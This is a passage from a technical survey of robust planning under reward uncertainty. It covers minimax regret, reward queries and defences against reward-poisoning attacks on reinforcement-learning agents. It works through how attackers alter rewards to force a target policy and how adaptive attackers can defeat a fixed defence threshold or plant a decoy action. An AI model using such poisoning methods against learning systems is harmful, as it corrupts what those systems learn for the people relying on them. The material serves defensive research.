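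A partial list also comes with a guarantee. Suppose that for every reward in the set, the best listed policy scores within ε of the optimum. Leaving out rivals can only lower the computed minimax regret, and it hides at most ε of any policy's true regret. The chosen policy's maximum regret is therefore within ε of the smallest possible. (Regan and Boutilier state this bound as 2ε, which is looser than necessary.)

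### Asking about the reward

Someone who knows the true reward can shrink the set by answering questions. In the two-state example, r, the reward for staying in B, again lies between 1.00 and 1.20. Staying in A has a maximum regret of 0.08, and moving at once has a maximum regret of 0.10. The policy with the smallest maximum regret, 0.044, moves with a probability of about 7.4% at each step in A. The agent could then ask whether r is at least 1.10. If the answer is no, staying in A is optimal for every remaining value, so the agent doesn't need to know r exactly. If the answer is yes, the minimax regret falls to 0.009.

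Regan and Boutilier use questions of this kind, each halving the interval for one reward. To choose which reward to ask about, they multiply the width of each interval by the share of time that either the minimax-regret policy or the adversary's rival policy spends on the corresponding state-action pair, and pick the reward with the largest product. Asking about a reward that neither policy collects cannot reduce the current regret.

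In random problems with 50 unknown rewards, this rule brought the minimax regret to zero in fewer than 100 questions on average, while the total width of the intervals was still 67.8% of its starting value. Always halving the widest interval cut that total to 15.6%, but reduced regret more slowly. In a model of a data centre that divides resources between two servers, regret was almost zero after 200 questions, which covered about 107 of the reward function's 900 entries.

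The agent has to recompute minimax regret between questions, and a short list of nondominated policies helps with this. Regan and Boutilier, in *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs*, build the list so that its error ε is always known. Each listed policy is the best on the list over some region of the reward set, and the error on that region is convex, so it is largest at a corner. Their algorithm computes the optimal policy at each corner and adds the one that would correct the largest error. After each answer, it drops policies that can no longer be optimal, which makes room for others.

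They tested this on a model of a system that prompts people with dementia through tasks such as washing their hands, with 12 unknown reward values. With a fixed list, short enough to give an answer within a second, the guaranteed regret levelled off at about 18% of its initial level after 40 questions. When they updated the list during ten-second pauses between questions, they reached the optimal policy after about 60 questions, with fewer than 5% of all nondominated policies on the list.

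### Several prepared policies, and sets the agent must learn

Sometimes an agent learns which situation it faces just before it acts, but has time to prepare only a few policies in advance. A rescue team, for example, might train for several possible layouts of a disaster area and see the real one on arrival. *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (Lutz, Vos and colleagues, 2026) looks for the set of k policies that minimises the maximum regret when the agent can use the best of them for the situation it finds. In the example with R₁ and R₂, the best choice for k = 1 is X, with a maximum regret of 2. For k = 2, it is X and Z, which together reduce the maximum regret to zero.

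Their setting also differs from the earlier ones in other ways. They consider a finite list of possible environments, which may differ in transition probabilities as well as rewards, and allow only deterministic policies. They prove that the problem is NP-hard even for k = 1. When policies can be randomised and the environments on the list differ only in rewards, a single linear program can minimise the maximum regret, so the hardness must come from the differing transition probabilities, the restriction to deterministic policies, or both.

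Banning randomisation is enough by itself to make minimising maximum regret NP-hard. Suppose each of several equally likely starting states offers an item, and the agent must choose whether the item counts under R₁ or R₂. Finding the smallest maximum regret then shows whether the items can be split into two piles of equal value, which is an NP-complete problem. An agent that may randomise can toss a coin for each item, which splits the value equally in expectation.

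Lutz and colleagues solve the problem exactly with a search that assigns environments to groups and finds one policy for each group, discarding branches that cannot beat the best solution so far. In all six of their problem types, adding a second policy reduced regret more than adding any later one, and in two types it eliminated regret. With one policy (k = 1) and a five-minute limit, the search proved its answer optimal in 9 of 13 cases, compared with 3 for an earlier mixed-integer method. It solved one of the nine, a maintenance problem with 501 states and 18 possible sets of costs, in 9 seconds.

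*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) studies a learner that knows its reward function but not how its actions lead to outcomes. The learner chooses repeatedly among actions, called arms, and there are no states. Each hypothesis assigns every arm a set of possible outcome distributions, and in each round an adversary may use any distribution in the true hypothesis's set for the chosen arm. The learner tries to match the best reward it could have guaranteed had it known the true hypothesis, so it is in effect a maximin planner that must learn its uncertainty set.

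Kosoy and Pathak give a polynomial-time algorithm for the case where the arms and the outcomes each fill a ball and the hypotheses are linear constraints. Its total shortfall after T rounds is of order √T, up to logarithmic factors. The problem is NP-hard if the outcomes instead fill a simplex (the set of all probability distributions over a finite list) or the arms fill a general polytope, even for a learner that already knows the true hypothesis.

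Maximin planning for uncertain rewards takes one linear program because the reward set stays the same whatever the agent does. The worst-case score is therefore a minimum of linear functions of ψ, which has no misleading local maxima. In the bandit problem, however, choosing a different arm changes which outcomes are possible. This makes the worst-case reward convex in the arm, so maximising it is hard for the same reason as finding the maximum regret.

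### Is maximin too cautious?

Xu and Mannor object that planning for the worst case can produce mediocre results under every possible reward. In the example, replacing the minimax-regret mixture with the maximin mixture gains 1 if R₂ is true and loses 5 if R₁ is true. They also point out that worst-case planning ignores any best guess about the reward, and that its result depends heavily on the exact boundaries of the set, which people often choose ad hoc.

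The maximin choice can depend heavily on the set of rewards. If we add a third possible reward under which every policy scores 0, every policy's worst-case score becomes 0 unless it was already negative. Maximin then can't choose among the policies tied at 0, even though the new reward gives no reason to prefer one policy to another. Adding 8 to every entry of R₂ instead changes no comparison between policies under R₂, but it switches the best single policy by the maximin criterion from Y to X.

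Neither change affects regret. Regan and Boutilier argue that regret is the more natural measure because it penalises a policy under a given reward only if another policy would do better under that reward. But multiplying R₂ by 20 changes the best single policy by minimax regret from X to Z, so the possible rewards need a common scale. The criterion also depends on which policies are available. If the agent gains a fourth policy that scores 0 under R₁ and 20 under R₂, the ranking of X, Y and Z by maximum regret reverses. Leonard Savage, the statistician who suggested the criterion, did not endorse it. Low regret also does not guarantee an acceptable score. If any score below 3 were a disaster, the agent in the example should use the maximin mixture.

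Xu and Mannor propose a compromise for an agent with a best guess about the reward. The agent maximises λ times its score under that guess plus (1 − λ) times its worst-case score. Their algorithm finds the solutions for every λ between 0 and 1, so a person can see the whole trade-off before choosing. In a machine-maintenance problem, planning for the best guess alone gave an expected cost of 16.79 and a worst-case cost of 29.28. Planning for the worst case alone cut the worst-case cost by 12%, to 25.68, but raised the expected cost by about 12%, to 18.76.

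An agent that can ask questions may not need a cautious policy for long. In Regan and Boutilier's random problems, minimax-regret policies came much closer to the true optimum than maximin policies did after the same number of questions. Except at the start, the regret-based method even achieved better worst-case scores than methods that maximised those scores directly, because its questions were more informative. However, the simulated users in these tests always answered correctly. A single wrong answer can remove the true reward from the set, and then neither criterion guarantees anything.

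## Working back from a poisoned reward to the possible true ones

An agent with a poisoned reward sees only the altered numbers, not a set of possible true rewards. Some attacker could have produced those numbers from any true reward. In the 2023 journal version of their paper on reward poisoning, Banihashem and colleagues show that the agent can still work out a useful reward set if the attacker solved the forcing problem for some target policy and gap ε, and so changed the reward no more than it had to. For any candidate true reward, the agent can check whether this attacker would have turned it into the observed reward. The candidates that pass make up the reward set, and the agent adopts the maximin policy over them.

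Other defences usually assume a limit on how much an attacker can corrupt, such as a maximum number of episodes. Here the change to the reward can be any size, as long as it is no larger than the attacker needs. But the agent must know the transition probabilities, the gap, and how the attacker measures the size of a change. For now, we assume the measure is Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The agent doesn't need to be told the target policy, because that is the only optimal policy under the poisoned reward.

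### An attack on a single state

Suppose there is one state, the gap is 1, and the agent sees rewards of 7, 8 and 7 for three actions U, T and V. The target must be T. The agent also knows that the cheapest Euclidean attack cuts the highest rival rewards to a common level and raises the target's reward by the total of the cuts. If u and v are the unknown cuts to U and V, the true rewards were

7 + u for U, 8 − u − v for T, and 7 + v for V,

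where neither cut is negative. If there are other actions with rewards below 7, the attacker had no reason to touch them, so the agent already sees their true rewards.

A policy that plays the three actions with probabilities p(U), p(T) and p(V) has the true score

7p(U) + 8p(T) + 7p(V) + u·(p(U) − p(T)) + v·(p(V) − p(T)).

If the agent plays T more often than U, the factor multiplying u is negative, so a large enough u makes the score arbitrarily low. The same is true for V and v. The agent can therefore guarantee a minimum score only by playing T no more often than either U or V. Under that restriction, the worst case is u = v = 0, where the true score equals the poisoned score. Since T has the highest poisoned reward, the agent should play it as often as the restriction allows, which is one third of the time.

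In the example that Banihashem and colleagues give, the true rewards are 10, 3 and 9, so u = 3 and v = 2.

| Policy | Poisoned score | Worst-case score | True score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always T (no defence) | 8 | no lower limit | 3 |
| U, T and V equally often (the defence) | 7.33 | 7.33 | 7.33 |
| U and V equally often | 7 | 7 | 9.5 |

The best possible true score is 10, so the defence loses 2.67, while a trusting agent loses 7. The last row, which simply avoids the target's action, loses even less. The maximin criterion rules it out because the attacker might have changed nothing, in which case it would earn 7 instead of 7.33. The agent therefore gives up more than two points to avoid a possible loss of a third of a point.

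Minimax regret cannot help choose a policy here, because every policy has infinite maximum regret. If u is enormous and v is zero, only an agent that always plays U avoids enormous regret, and the same holds for V if the values are swapped.

### The cone of possible rewards

The same reasoning works with many states. The attacker only has to make the target policy beat its neighbours, the policies that differ from it in one state. Let dᵢ be the occupancy measure of neighbour i minus that of the target. Under a reward R, the target beats neighbour i by at least ε when dᵢ·R ≤ −ε. The attacker picks the reward R̂ that is closest to the true reward R̄ while satisfying all of these inequalities.

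Some of the inequalities will be tight, meaning that the target beats the neighbour by exactly ε under R̂. These are the traces of the attack. Lowering dᵢ·R at the least Euclidean cost means moving the reward in the direction of −dᵢ, and an economical attacker stops as soon as the lead reaches ε. A neighbour that trails by more than ε did not affect the final choice. Running the attack backwards gives

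R̄ = R̂ + Σ αᵢ dᵢ,

where the sum covers the tight neighbours and no αᵢ is negative. Banihashem and colleagues derive this from the standard optimality conditions for convex problems, which show that no other true rewards are possible.

To check that every reward of this form does lead to R̂, let R be any other reward that satisfies the attacker's inequalities. For a tight neighbour, dᵢ·R is at most −ε, which is the value of dᵢ·R̂, so dᵢ·(R − R̂) ≤ 0. The step from R̂ to R therefore makes an angle of at least 90 degrees with the step from R̂ to R̄. This means R is farther from R̄ than R̂ is, so the attacker would have preferred R̂.

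The reward set is thus a cone. Its tip is the poisoned reward, and it extends without limit in the directions dᵢ. In the one-state example, one direction raises U and lowers T by the same amount, and the other raises V and lowers T by the same amount.

### The linear program and its guarantee

Take any policy with occupancy measure ψ. Its true score is

ψ·R̄ = ψ·R̂ + Σ αᵢ (dᵢ·ψ).

If dᵢ·ψ is negative for some tight neighbour, a large αᵢ drives the true score down without limit. If it is never negative, every term in the sum is at least zero, and the true score is at least the poisoned score. That is the whole proof of the guarantee. The agent cannot improve on the bound for a given policy, because R̂ is itself one of the possible true rewards. It can only look for the policy with the highest bound:

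maximise ψ·R̂ over ψ,
subject to the flow constraints and dᵢ·ψ ≥ 0 for every tight neighbour i.

Everything in this linear program is known to the agent, so it can compute its guaranteed score before it acts.

Since dᵢ is the neighbour's occupancy measure minus the target's, the new constraint dᵢ·ψ ≥ 0 means that ψ overlaps with the neighbour's occupancy measure at least as much as with the target's, where overlap is the inner product. A policy that never takes the target's action in any state has no overlap with the target, so it always satisfies the constraint, and the program therefore always has a solution.

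When actions do not affect the next state, the solution has the same form as in the one-state example. In each state, the agent chooses with equal probability among the target's action and every action whose poisoned reward is exactly ε/μ(s) lower, where μ(s) is the share of time spent in that state. If no action meets this condition, the agent follows the target. Its true score then equals its poisoned score.

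### When actions lead to different states

In the two-state example, actions have later consequences. With r = 1, the smallest Euclidean attack that makes moving better by 0.1 changes the true rewards of 1, 0 and 1 to 0.890, 0.011 and 1.099. The target policy has one neighbour, the policy of staying in A, and the direction d is (1, −0.1, −0.9).

Again, a, b and c are the shares of time the agent spends staying in A, moving, and staying in B. The constraint is a − 0.1b − 0.9c ≥ 0. Substituting a = 1 − 10b and c = 9b gives b ≤ 1/18.2, or about 0.055. The poisoned score rises with b, so the agent chooses the largest allowed b, which means moving with a probability of about 11% at each step in A. Its true score is 0.945, compared with 0.9 for the target policy and 1 for staying in A.

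The defence can also recommend the attacker's target policy. Suppose the agent makes one choice and then stays in X or Y for good, with γ = 0.9. The target action leads to X with probability 0.6 and to Y with probability 0.4, while the alternative always leads to X. The true reward is 1 for each step in X and 0 otherwise, so the target action scores 0.54 and the alternative 0.90. To make the target action score 0.1 higher than the alternative, the attacker mainly lowers the reward in X to 0.407 and raises the reward in Y to 0.593.

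The alternative spends nearly all its time in X, where the target also spends most of its time, so the target overlaps more with the alternative (0.486) than with itself (0.431). The target policy therefore satisfies the constraint, and the linear program selects it because it is also the best policy under the poisoned reward. The guarantee holds, since the target's true score of 0.54 is above its poisoned score of 0.45, but the agent does what the attacker wanted and gives up 0.36 in true score.

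### How much of the damage the defence undoes

A lower bound on the true score does not limit how far the agent falls short of the best policy. In the 2021 preprint, Banihashem and colleagues compare this shortfall with the target policy's. Write L for a policy's shortfall in true score and g for the poisoned score that the defence gives up relative to the target. Then

L(defence) ≤ max( g, κ·(L(target) + ε) + g − ε ),

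provided that dᵢ·ψ is at least as large for the defence as for the target, for every tight neighbour i.

The factor κ lies between 0 and 1. It equals ζ/(1 + ζ), where ζ is the largest value, over all tight neighbours and all deterministic policies π, of

(dᵢ·ψ(π) − dᵢ·ψ(defence)) / (dᵢ·ψ(defence) − dᵢ·ψ(target)).

If actions do not affect transitions, κ is at most 1/2, so the defence removes at least half the damage, apart from the terms in g and ε. In the one-state example, the bound is 3.67 and the actual shortfall is 2.67. In the two-state example, κ is 0.549 and the bound is exact, with the defence falling short by 0.055 and the target by 0.1. In the example with X and Y, κ is 1, and the bound guarantees only that the defence is no worse than the target.

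If the condition fails for some tight neighbour, the defence can be arbitrarily worse than doing nothing, because the target's true score then contains a larger multiple of αᵢ than the defence's does, and αᵢ has no upper limit. This can happen only if there are at least two tight neighbours. The target must overlap too little with one of them, since otherwise the linear program would have chosen the target, and it must overlap more than the defence does with another.

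Banihashem and colleagues also give a simpler sufficient test for the condition. Let β be the largest effect that changing one of the target's actions can have on the share of time in any state, and let μ_min be the smallest share of time that any policy spends in any state. The condition holds if β ≤ μ_min², and κ is then at most (1 + 2x)/(2 + x), where x = β/μ_min². This test is very strict. With 100 states, μ_min is at most 0.01, so β can be at most 0.0001, which leaves the agent almost no influence over where it goes. An agent is better off checking the original condition, since it can compute every quantity in it.

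No defence can improve on the factor of 1/2 in general. Suppose there is one state, with a poisoned reward of ε for the target action and 0 for each of k others. Any policy plays at least one of those k actions with probability at most 1/k. That action's true reward might have been a large number η, and the target's ε − η. The target then falls short of the optimum by 2η − ε, and the agent by at least (1 − 1/k)η. As k and η grow, the agent's minimum shortfall approaches half the target's.

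### Tests on a chain and two navigation tasks

Banihashem and colleagues first tried the defence on Rakhsha and colleagues' four-state chain, where the agent goes left or right and occasionally moves to a random state instead. The two middle states give a reward of 0.5 per step, the right end −0.5 and the left end −2.5. The best policy moves back and forth between the middle states. The attacker wants the agent to go right in every state, which keeps it at the right end most of the time.

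With γ = 0.99 and a gap of 0.1, the attacker's main changes were to cut the rewards for shuttling to around 0.1 and to raise the reward for going right at the right end from −0.5 to 0.19.

| Policy | True score | Poisoned score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best under the true reward | 0.34 | −0.03 |
| Attacker's target | −0.42 | 0.11 |
| Defence | 0.03 | 0.03 |

An agent that trusts the poisoned reward loses 0.76 to the attack, and the defence recovers 0.45 of that. The defence's policy differs from the attacker's target policy in only one state, the middle state next to the right end, where it goes left with 94% probability. At the right end it still goes right, as the attacker intended, so it leaves that state only when it slips.

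The other two tasks are larger. One is the nine-state navigation task, where the attack lowers a trusting agent's score by 0.71. The other is a grid with 18 states and four actions, where the reward is −1 for entering an ordinary square, −10 for a hazardous square and 2 for the goal. In the grid, the target policy scores −1.75 and the best policy −0.70. Banihashem and colleagues varied the attacker's gap from 0.1 to 0.9. In both tasks, the defence scored well above the target policy whenever the agent assumed a high enough upper limit for the gap.

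The attacker in these tests behaved exactly as the theory assumes, so the lower bound on the true score was certain to hold. The tests are useful for measuring the size of the improvement over the target policy, which the bound does not guarantee. However, they cover only three small environments, which is weak evidence of how often that improvement is large.

### Noise before and after the attack

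The defence relies on exact equalities, so it could be fragile. Banihashem and colleagues tested this by adding random noise to the rewards, with a standard deviation of up to 0.5, and averaging over 100 runs for each setting. In one experiment, they added the noise to the true reward before the attack, as if the attacker had misjudged that reward. In the other, they added it to the poisoned reward before the agent saw it. The defence outscored the target policy in both experiments, but noise added after the attack did more harm.

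Noise added to the true reward before the attack leaves the attack's traces intact, because the poisoned reward is still the exact solution of a forcing problem for a slightly different reward. The guarantee holds for that noisy reward, so the agent's score under the original true reward can fall below the bound by at most the average noise on the state-action pairs it visits.

Noise added after the attack breaks the ties that the agent uses to identify tight neighbours. In the one-state example, suppose the noise changes the poisoned rewards from 7, 8 and 7 to 7.1, 8 and 6.9. Only U then seems to trail the target by the smallest margin, so the agent concludes that the attacker did not change V's reward. It mixes U and T equally and expects a score of at least 7.55, but its true score is 6.5.

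The natural remedy is to count a neighbour as tight if it is nearly tight. Banihashem and colleagues normally used a tolerance of 0.0001, just above the precision of their solver. Raising it to 0.1 made the defence more robust to noise. In the one-state example, a tolerance of 0.3 would restore the equal mixture of three actions and the true score of 7.33. But too high a tolerance also includes neighbours that the attacker did not need to push down, and these false constraints can lower the score when there is no noise. Banihashem and colleagues leave open how to choose the tolerance systematically.

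### Computing time

Before solving the linear program, the agent must compute the target policy and the occupancy measures of all its neighbours. Each occupancy measure requires solving |S| linear equations, which takes about |S|³ operations, so computing all of them takes about |S|⁴|A|. The linear program has on the order of |S||A| variables and constraints and takes O(|S|⁴|A|⁴) time in the worst case, which dominates the total.

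Actual running times grew much more slowly. Banihashem and colleagues lengthened the chain and timed both the attack and the defence on a laptop.

| States | Attack | Defence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 0.01 s | 0.05 s |
| 20 | 0.01 s | 0.17 s |
| 50 | 0.04 s | 0.56 s |
| 100 | 0.13 s | 1.83 s |

Going from 50 to 100 states made the defence about 3.3 times slower. The defence takes longer than the attack, partly because of the preparatory work, but the two problems are similar in size, so Banihashem and colleagues expect the defence to be feasible wherever the attack is. Both the attack and the defence require a complete list of states and accurate transition probabilities, which rules out most large reinforcement-learning problems.

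The attacker in the work above plans a single attack and ignores the defence. *Online Defense Strategies for Reinforcement Learning Against Adaptive Reward Poisoning* (Nika, Singla and Radanovic, 2023) instead studies a game of T rounds against an attacker who adapts. One of the paper's algorithms learns the defence's parameter during play, and its total shortfall relative to always using the best parameter is of order √T, up to logarithmic factors.

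## What the defence must know about the attacker

The defence in the previous section assumes that the attacker minimised Euclidean distance, used a gap the agent knows, and did not anticipate the defence. Banihashem and colleagues also examine what happens when the agent doesn't know which distance measure or gap the attacker used.

### Not knowing how the attacker measures changes

The p-norms, (Σ |change|ᵖ)^(1/p) for p of at least 1, are a standard family of measures. With p = 1 the norm is the sum of the absolute changes, and with p = 2 it is the Euclidean distance. As p grows, the largest change has more influence, and in the limit the norm equals the size of that change (the maximum norm).

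| What the agent knows about the attacker's measure | Can it guarantee a minimum true score? | Finding the best guarantee |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | No | – |
| Some p-norm with finite p | Yes | NP-hard |
| Maximum norm | Not in every problem | NP-hard |
| Euclidean distance | Yes | Polynomial time |
| Sum of changes | Yes | Polynomial time |

If the attacker might not care how much it changes the reward, the agent can learn nothing from the reward it observes, and every policy's true score could be arbitrarily low.

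With any finite p, the attacker never raises the reward for an action that the target policy does not take. If it had, restoring that reward to its true value would make the total change smaller without changing the target's score or raising any rival's, so the original attack would not have been the smallest that works. The true rewards for non-target actions are therefore at least as high as the poisoned ones. A policy that never takes the target's action in any state collects only these rewards, so its true score is at least its poisoned score.

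This gives the agent a simple fallback: delete the target's actions and plan as usual with the poisoned reward. In the earlier one-state example, T is the target, and the poisoned rewards for U, T and V are 7, 8 and 7. With the fallback, the agent plays U or V and guarantees 7, while an agent that knows the attacker used Euclidean distance can guarantee 7.33. If p could be 1, no policy can guarantee more than 7, because the attacker might have raised T's reward by any amount and changed nothing else, so any chance of playing T risks an unlimited loss.

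Assuming the wrong norm can lower the true score much more. If the true rewards are 10, 3 and 9 and the gap is 1, an attacker that minimises the sum of its changes can raise T from 3 to 11. An agent that assumes Euclidean distance then mixes U and T equally and expects at least 10.5, but its true score is 6.5, compared with 10 for the fallback.

However, the fallback can be much worse than no defence. In the four-state chain from the previous section, the target policy always goes right and has a true score of −0.42. The fallback always goes left and has a true score of about −2.0, because it spends most of its time at the left end, where the reward is −2.5 per step. Its poisoned score is also about −2.0, so the guarantee holds despite the low true score.

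Finding the best guarantee is harder than finding the fallback. As with Euclidean distance, no policy can guarantee more than its poisoned score, and the target has the highest poisoned score. The best guarantee can therefore equal the target's poisoned score only if the target's true score is never lower than that. Banihashem and colleagues prove that deciding whether this condition holds is NP-hard when the agent knows only that p is finite.

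The difficulty comes from large values of p. Each tight neighbour (a policy that trails the target by exactly the gap) contributes a non-negative multiple of its direction dᵢ, as in the Euclidean case. Let x be the sum of these contributions for one state-action pair. For p above 1, the true reward of that pair exceeds the poisoned one by

sign(x) · |x|^(1/(p−1)).

At p = 2 this is x, so the reward set is a cone and a linear program is enough. As p grows, the exponent approaches zero, and every reward with a non-zero x changes by nearly the same amount. Then only the signs of x matter, and the agent has to search through combinations of them. The proof uses these combinations to encode 3SAT, the NP-complete problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false values satisfies a list of three-part conditions. The classification does not settle the complexity for other known values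 of p, such as p = 3.

With the maximum norm, the agent may have no guarantee at all. Suppose four actions have poisoned rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the first is the target and the gap is 1. The true rewards might have been 1 − x, x, −x and −x for some large x. To put the first action ahead by 1, the attacker must change some reward by at least x. Once it has done that, it can change every other reward by up to x at no extra cost, so it may also raise the last two to 0. If the agent plays the first action with probability p₁ and the second with probability p₂, its true score is

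p₁ + x(2p₂ − 1),

which has no lower limit when p₂ is below one half. Any of the three non-target actions could have been the good one, and the agent cannot play all three at least half the time. The example needs an attacker that makes pointless changes because they are free. If the attacker chose the smallest total change among equally cheap attacks, it would never raise a non-target reward, and the fallback would work again.

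When the attacker minimises the sum of its changes, it concentrates them where each unit of change has the most effect. For each state-action pair, the agent can use a linear program to check whether the attacker might have raised the reward. It then removes the suspect pairs and plans with the rest. This is less drastic than the fallback because it removes only some of the target's actions.

It can even leave all of them. In the two-state example with r = 1, the smallest attack by this measure lowers the reward for staying in A from 1 to 0.80 and changes nothing else. The agent can work out that the rewards for moving and for staying in B are genuine. Moving therefore guarantees 0.9, compared with 0.8 for staying, so the agent moves, as the attacker wanted, and gives up 0.1 of true score.

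### Not knowing the gap

An agent that doesn't know the attacker's gap can assume an upper limit for it. Banihashem and colleagues show that, with Euclidean distance, the agent then needs only one number from the poisoned reward, the smallest amount by which the target outscores any neighbour. If the attacker changed anything, that amount equals the attacker's gap.

If the smallest lead is within the assumed limit, the agent treats it as the gap and applies the defence. Otherwise, it concludes that nobody changed the reward and follows the target policy. A limit above the true gap is therefore harmless after an attack, because the agent finds the same policy as it would if given the true gap. But if there was no attack, a high limit can make the agent treat an ordinary runner-up as evidence of an attack. If the limit is below the true gap, the agent doesn't apply the defence even when there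 was an attack.

In the one-state example, the smallest lead is 1. The table compares the agent's true scores if the rewards were originally 10, 3 and 9 with its true scores if they were 7, 8 and 7 all along.

| Assumed limit | After an attack | Without an attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 or more (the agent defends) | 7.33 | 7.33 |
| Below 1 (the agent plays T) | 3 | 8 |

The agent loses 0.67 from a false alarm and 4.33 from a missed attack. If these were the only two possibilities, it should defend whenever it thinks an attack is more than about 13% likely. Maximin planning doesn't use such probabilities, and Banihashem and colleagues leave for future work a version that does.

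### An attacker who knows the limit

An attacker who knows the agent's limit can choose a gap just above it. Suppose the limit is 2 and the true rewards are again 10, 3 and 9. For a gap ε, the attack that changes the rewards least in Euclidean distance lowers U and V to (22 − ε)/3 and raises T to ε above that level.

| Attacker's gap | Poisoned rewards of U, T and V | Size of change | Agent's response | True score |
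| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 7, 8, 7 | 6.16 | Equal mixture | 7.33 |
| 2 | 6.67, 8.67, 6.67 | 6.98 | Equal mixture | 7.33 |
| 2.5 | 6.5, 9, 6.5 | 7.38 | Always T | 3 |

The attacker gets exactly the policy it wants by making a change 20% larger than the smallest one. Banihashem and colleagues point out that the agent should therefore consider how large a change the attacker would have to make when it chooses its limit. A higher limit forces the attacker to make a larger change but causes more false alarms. Banihashem and colleagues do not solve the resulting game between the agent and the attacker.

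An agent with no limit always defends, so the attacker cannot switch the defence off in this way. But an attacker who knows the defence has no reason to stick to the smallest change. Suppose there is a fourth action, W, with a true reward of 1. After making the attack with a gap of 1, the attacker also raises W to 7.1. W is now the closest action to the target, T, so the agent treats W as the only tight neighbour and mixes W and T equally. The agent expects to score at least 7.55, but its true score is 2, below T's true score of 3. The total change is 8.67.

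### Defence as a repeated game

If the defender faces the attacker many times, it can learn which defence parameter works. Nika and colleagues study a game with T rounds. In each round, the environment sets a new true reward, while the transition probabilities stay the same. The attacker chooses a gap and the defender chooses a parameter, each without seeing the other's choice. The defender then sees the poisoned reward, computes its policy and learns that policy's true score. The attacker has an unlimited budget and sees more than the defender does, including the probabilities with which the defender chose its parameter.

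Their algorithm Exp3-DARP applies Exp3, a standard method for learning from the results of one's own choices, to a list of D parameters. It works as follows:

1. Give every parameter the same weight.
2. In each round, usually pick a parameter with probability proportional to its weight, but occasionally pick one uniformly at random.
3. Divide the true score by the probability of having picked that parameter. This compensates for parameters that the defender rarely tries.
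4. Multiply the parameter's weight by an exponential function of the result, so that parameters with high scores become more likely.

If true scores lie between 0 and 1, the algorithm's total regret over T rounds with D parameters is at most of order √(T·D·ln D). With 20 parameters and 10,000 rounds, this is about 770, or 0.077 per round, up to a constant factor. No algorithm can improve on the √T growth if the environment can choose the rewards adversarially, even if the defender sees the true reward and the attacker's probabilities after each round.

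The regret compares the defender's performance with that of the best single parameter in hindsight, given the gaps that the attacker actually chose. Nika and colleagues call this benchmark demanding, because one parameter can produce a different policy for each poisoned reward. But it is lenient in two respects. Even the best parameter may leave the agent far from the true optimum, since the defence can undo only part of the damage. The comparison also holds the attacker's choices fixed, although an adaptive attacker would have responded differently to a different defender. Low regret therefore doesn't show that the defender has found the best way to influence the attacker.

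Their second algorithm, OMDUCB-DARP, needs more information and a more predictable environment. The true rewards must be independent draws from one distribution, and after each round the defender must see the true reward and the attacker's probabilities. The algorithm can then compute how every parameter would have scored against every gap. It averages these scores over the rounds and predicts the attacker's next move from the attacker's latest probabilities. Up to logarithmic factors, the bound on expected regret grows like T^(1/4) if the attacker uses Hedge, a standard learning method, and like T^(1/3) for a broader class of methods. If the attacker's gap never changes, the bound grows only logarithmically.

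Nika and colleagues also prove that simpler defenders can have regret proportional to T. This can happen to an agent that ignores the poisoned reward and learns only from past true rewards, even without an attack, because the reward changes every round. It can also happen to an agent that uses the poisoned reward but doesn't know the attack model, if the attacker can switch between models. In that case, the benchmark defender knows which model the attacker is using, so part of the regret measures the value of that knowledge.

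They tested the algorithms on a one-state problem with seven actions and on the nine-state navigation task and 18-state grid from the previous section. The attacker and the defender each chose from 20 gaps between 0 and 0.95. Over 10,000 rounds with adversarial rewards, regret grew in proportion to time for an agent with no defence and for one that always assumed a gap of 0.5, but more slowly for Exp3-DARP. In the navigation task, Exp3 applied directly to the 512 deterministic policies began to improve only very late. They did not try this on the grid because it has about 69 billion such policies. With random rewards and fuller feedback, OMDUCB-DARP settled within 100 rounds, and in about 30 on the grid.

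These tests are better evidence that the learning algorithms work than that they are needed. The attacker used the Euclidean attack, so a defender who knew there had been an attack could have calculated the gap directly from the poisoned reward. The only uncertainty would then be whether the attacker had changed anything. Learning should matter more for defences whose best parameter can't be calculated this way, such as the threshold for discarding outliers.

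Nika and colleagues leave open the version in which the defender commits to a parameter first and the attacker responds to it. The example with a limit of 2 is such a case, because the attacker can use any fixed limit to work out which gap to choose.

### Attackers that plan and agents that train against them

The attacker's best response may be easy to compute. *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) models an attacker that may alter the victim's rewards, actions or observations while the victim acts. For a reward attack, the attacker's state includes the victim's state, its action and the reward it is about to receive, and the attacker's action is the substitute reward. The paper shows that finding the best stealthy attack is then an ordinary planning problem in a larger Markov decision process. If the original process and the victim's policy are linear in known features,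 so is the attacker's process. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues had already used deep reinforcement learning to find effective reward attacks.

An attacker may not need to know the environment in advance either. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues give a test for whether an attacker can force a policy with little poisoning when actions share features. They also consider an attacker that first estimates the features' weights from samples, then uses those estimates in the same test and attack. They support this version with experiments but give no guarantee. They also extend the test to an attacker that would accept any of several similar policies. A problem that is robust against one target policy may still be vulnerable to a slightly different one. If the acceptable policies visit different states, the test must check each one separately.

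Banihashem and colleagues expect their maximin approach to remain useful in problems too large for a table of states, but leave that extension to future work. In *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks*, Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović (2025) train a transformer to cope with poisoned rewards without an explicit inversion. The transformer reads a record of past states, actions and rewards and predicts the best next action. Its weights stay fixed during use, so it adapts to a new task only through this record, which an attacker can corrupt.

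During training, Sasnauskas and colleagues pair each task with its own attacker, which alters the rewards in a fixed fraction of steps. The attacker learns to lower the agent's true reward and is penalised if its changes exceed a budget. Meanwhile, the agent learns to predict the truly optimal action from the corrupted record. Training aims for a Nash equilibrium, in which neither side could do better by changing only its own strategy, but it only approximates one.

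The trained agent doesn't need to know whether an attacker is present or how the attacker works, but training requires clean copies of the tasks and their optimal actions. The agent clearly outperformed standard and corruption-robust algorithms on one-state problems with learned attackers, and it also coped with adaptive attackers and problems with several states. It has no worst-case guarantee against attackers unlike those used in training.

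## Inferring the intended reward from a flawed proxy

An agent can infer something about the true reward from a poisoned one because the attacker chose the poisoned reward for a purpose. A designer who writes a proxy reward in good faith also has a purpose, usually to make the agent behave well in the environments they have in mind. The proxy is therefore good evidence about how to behave in those environments but poor evidence about anything absent from them.

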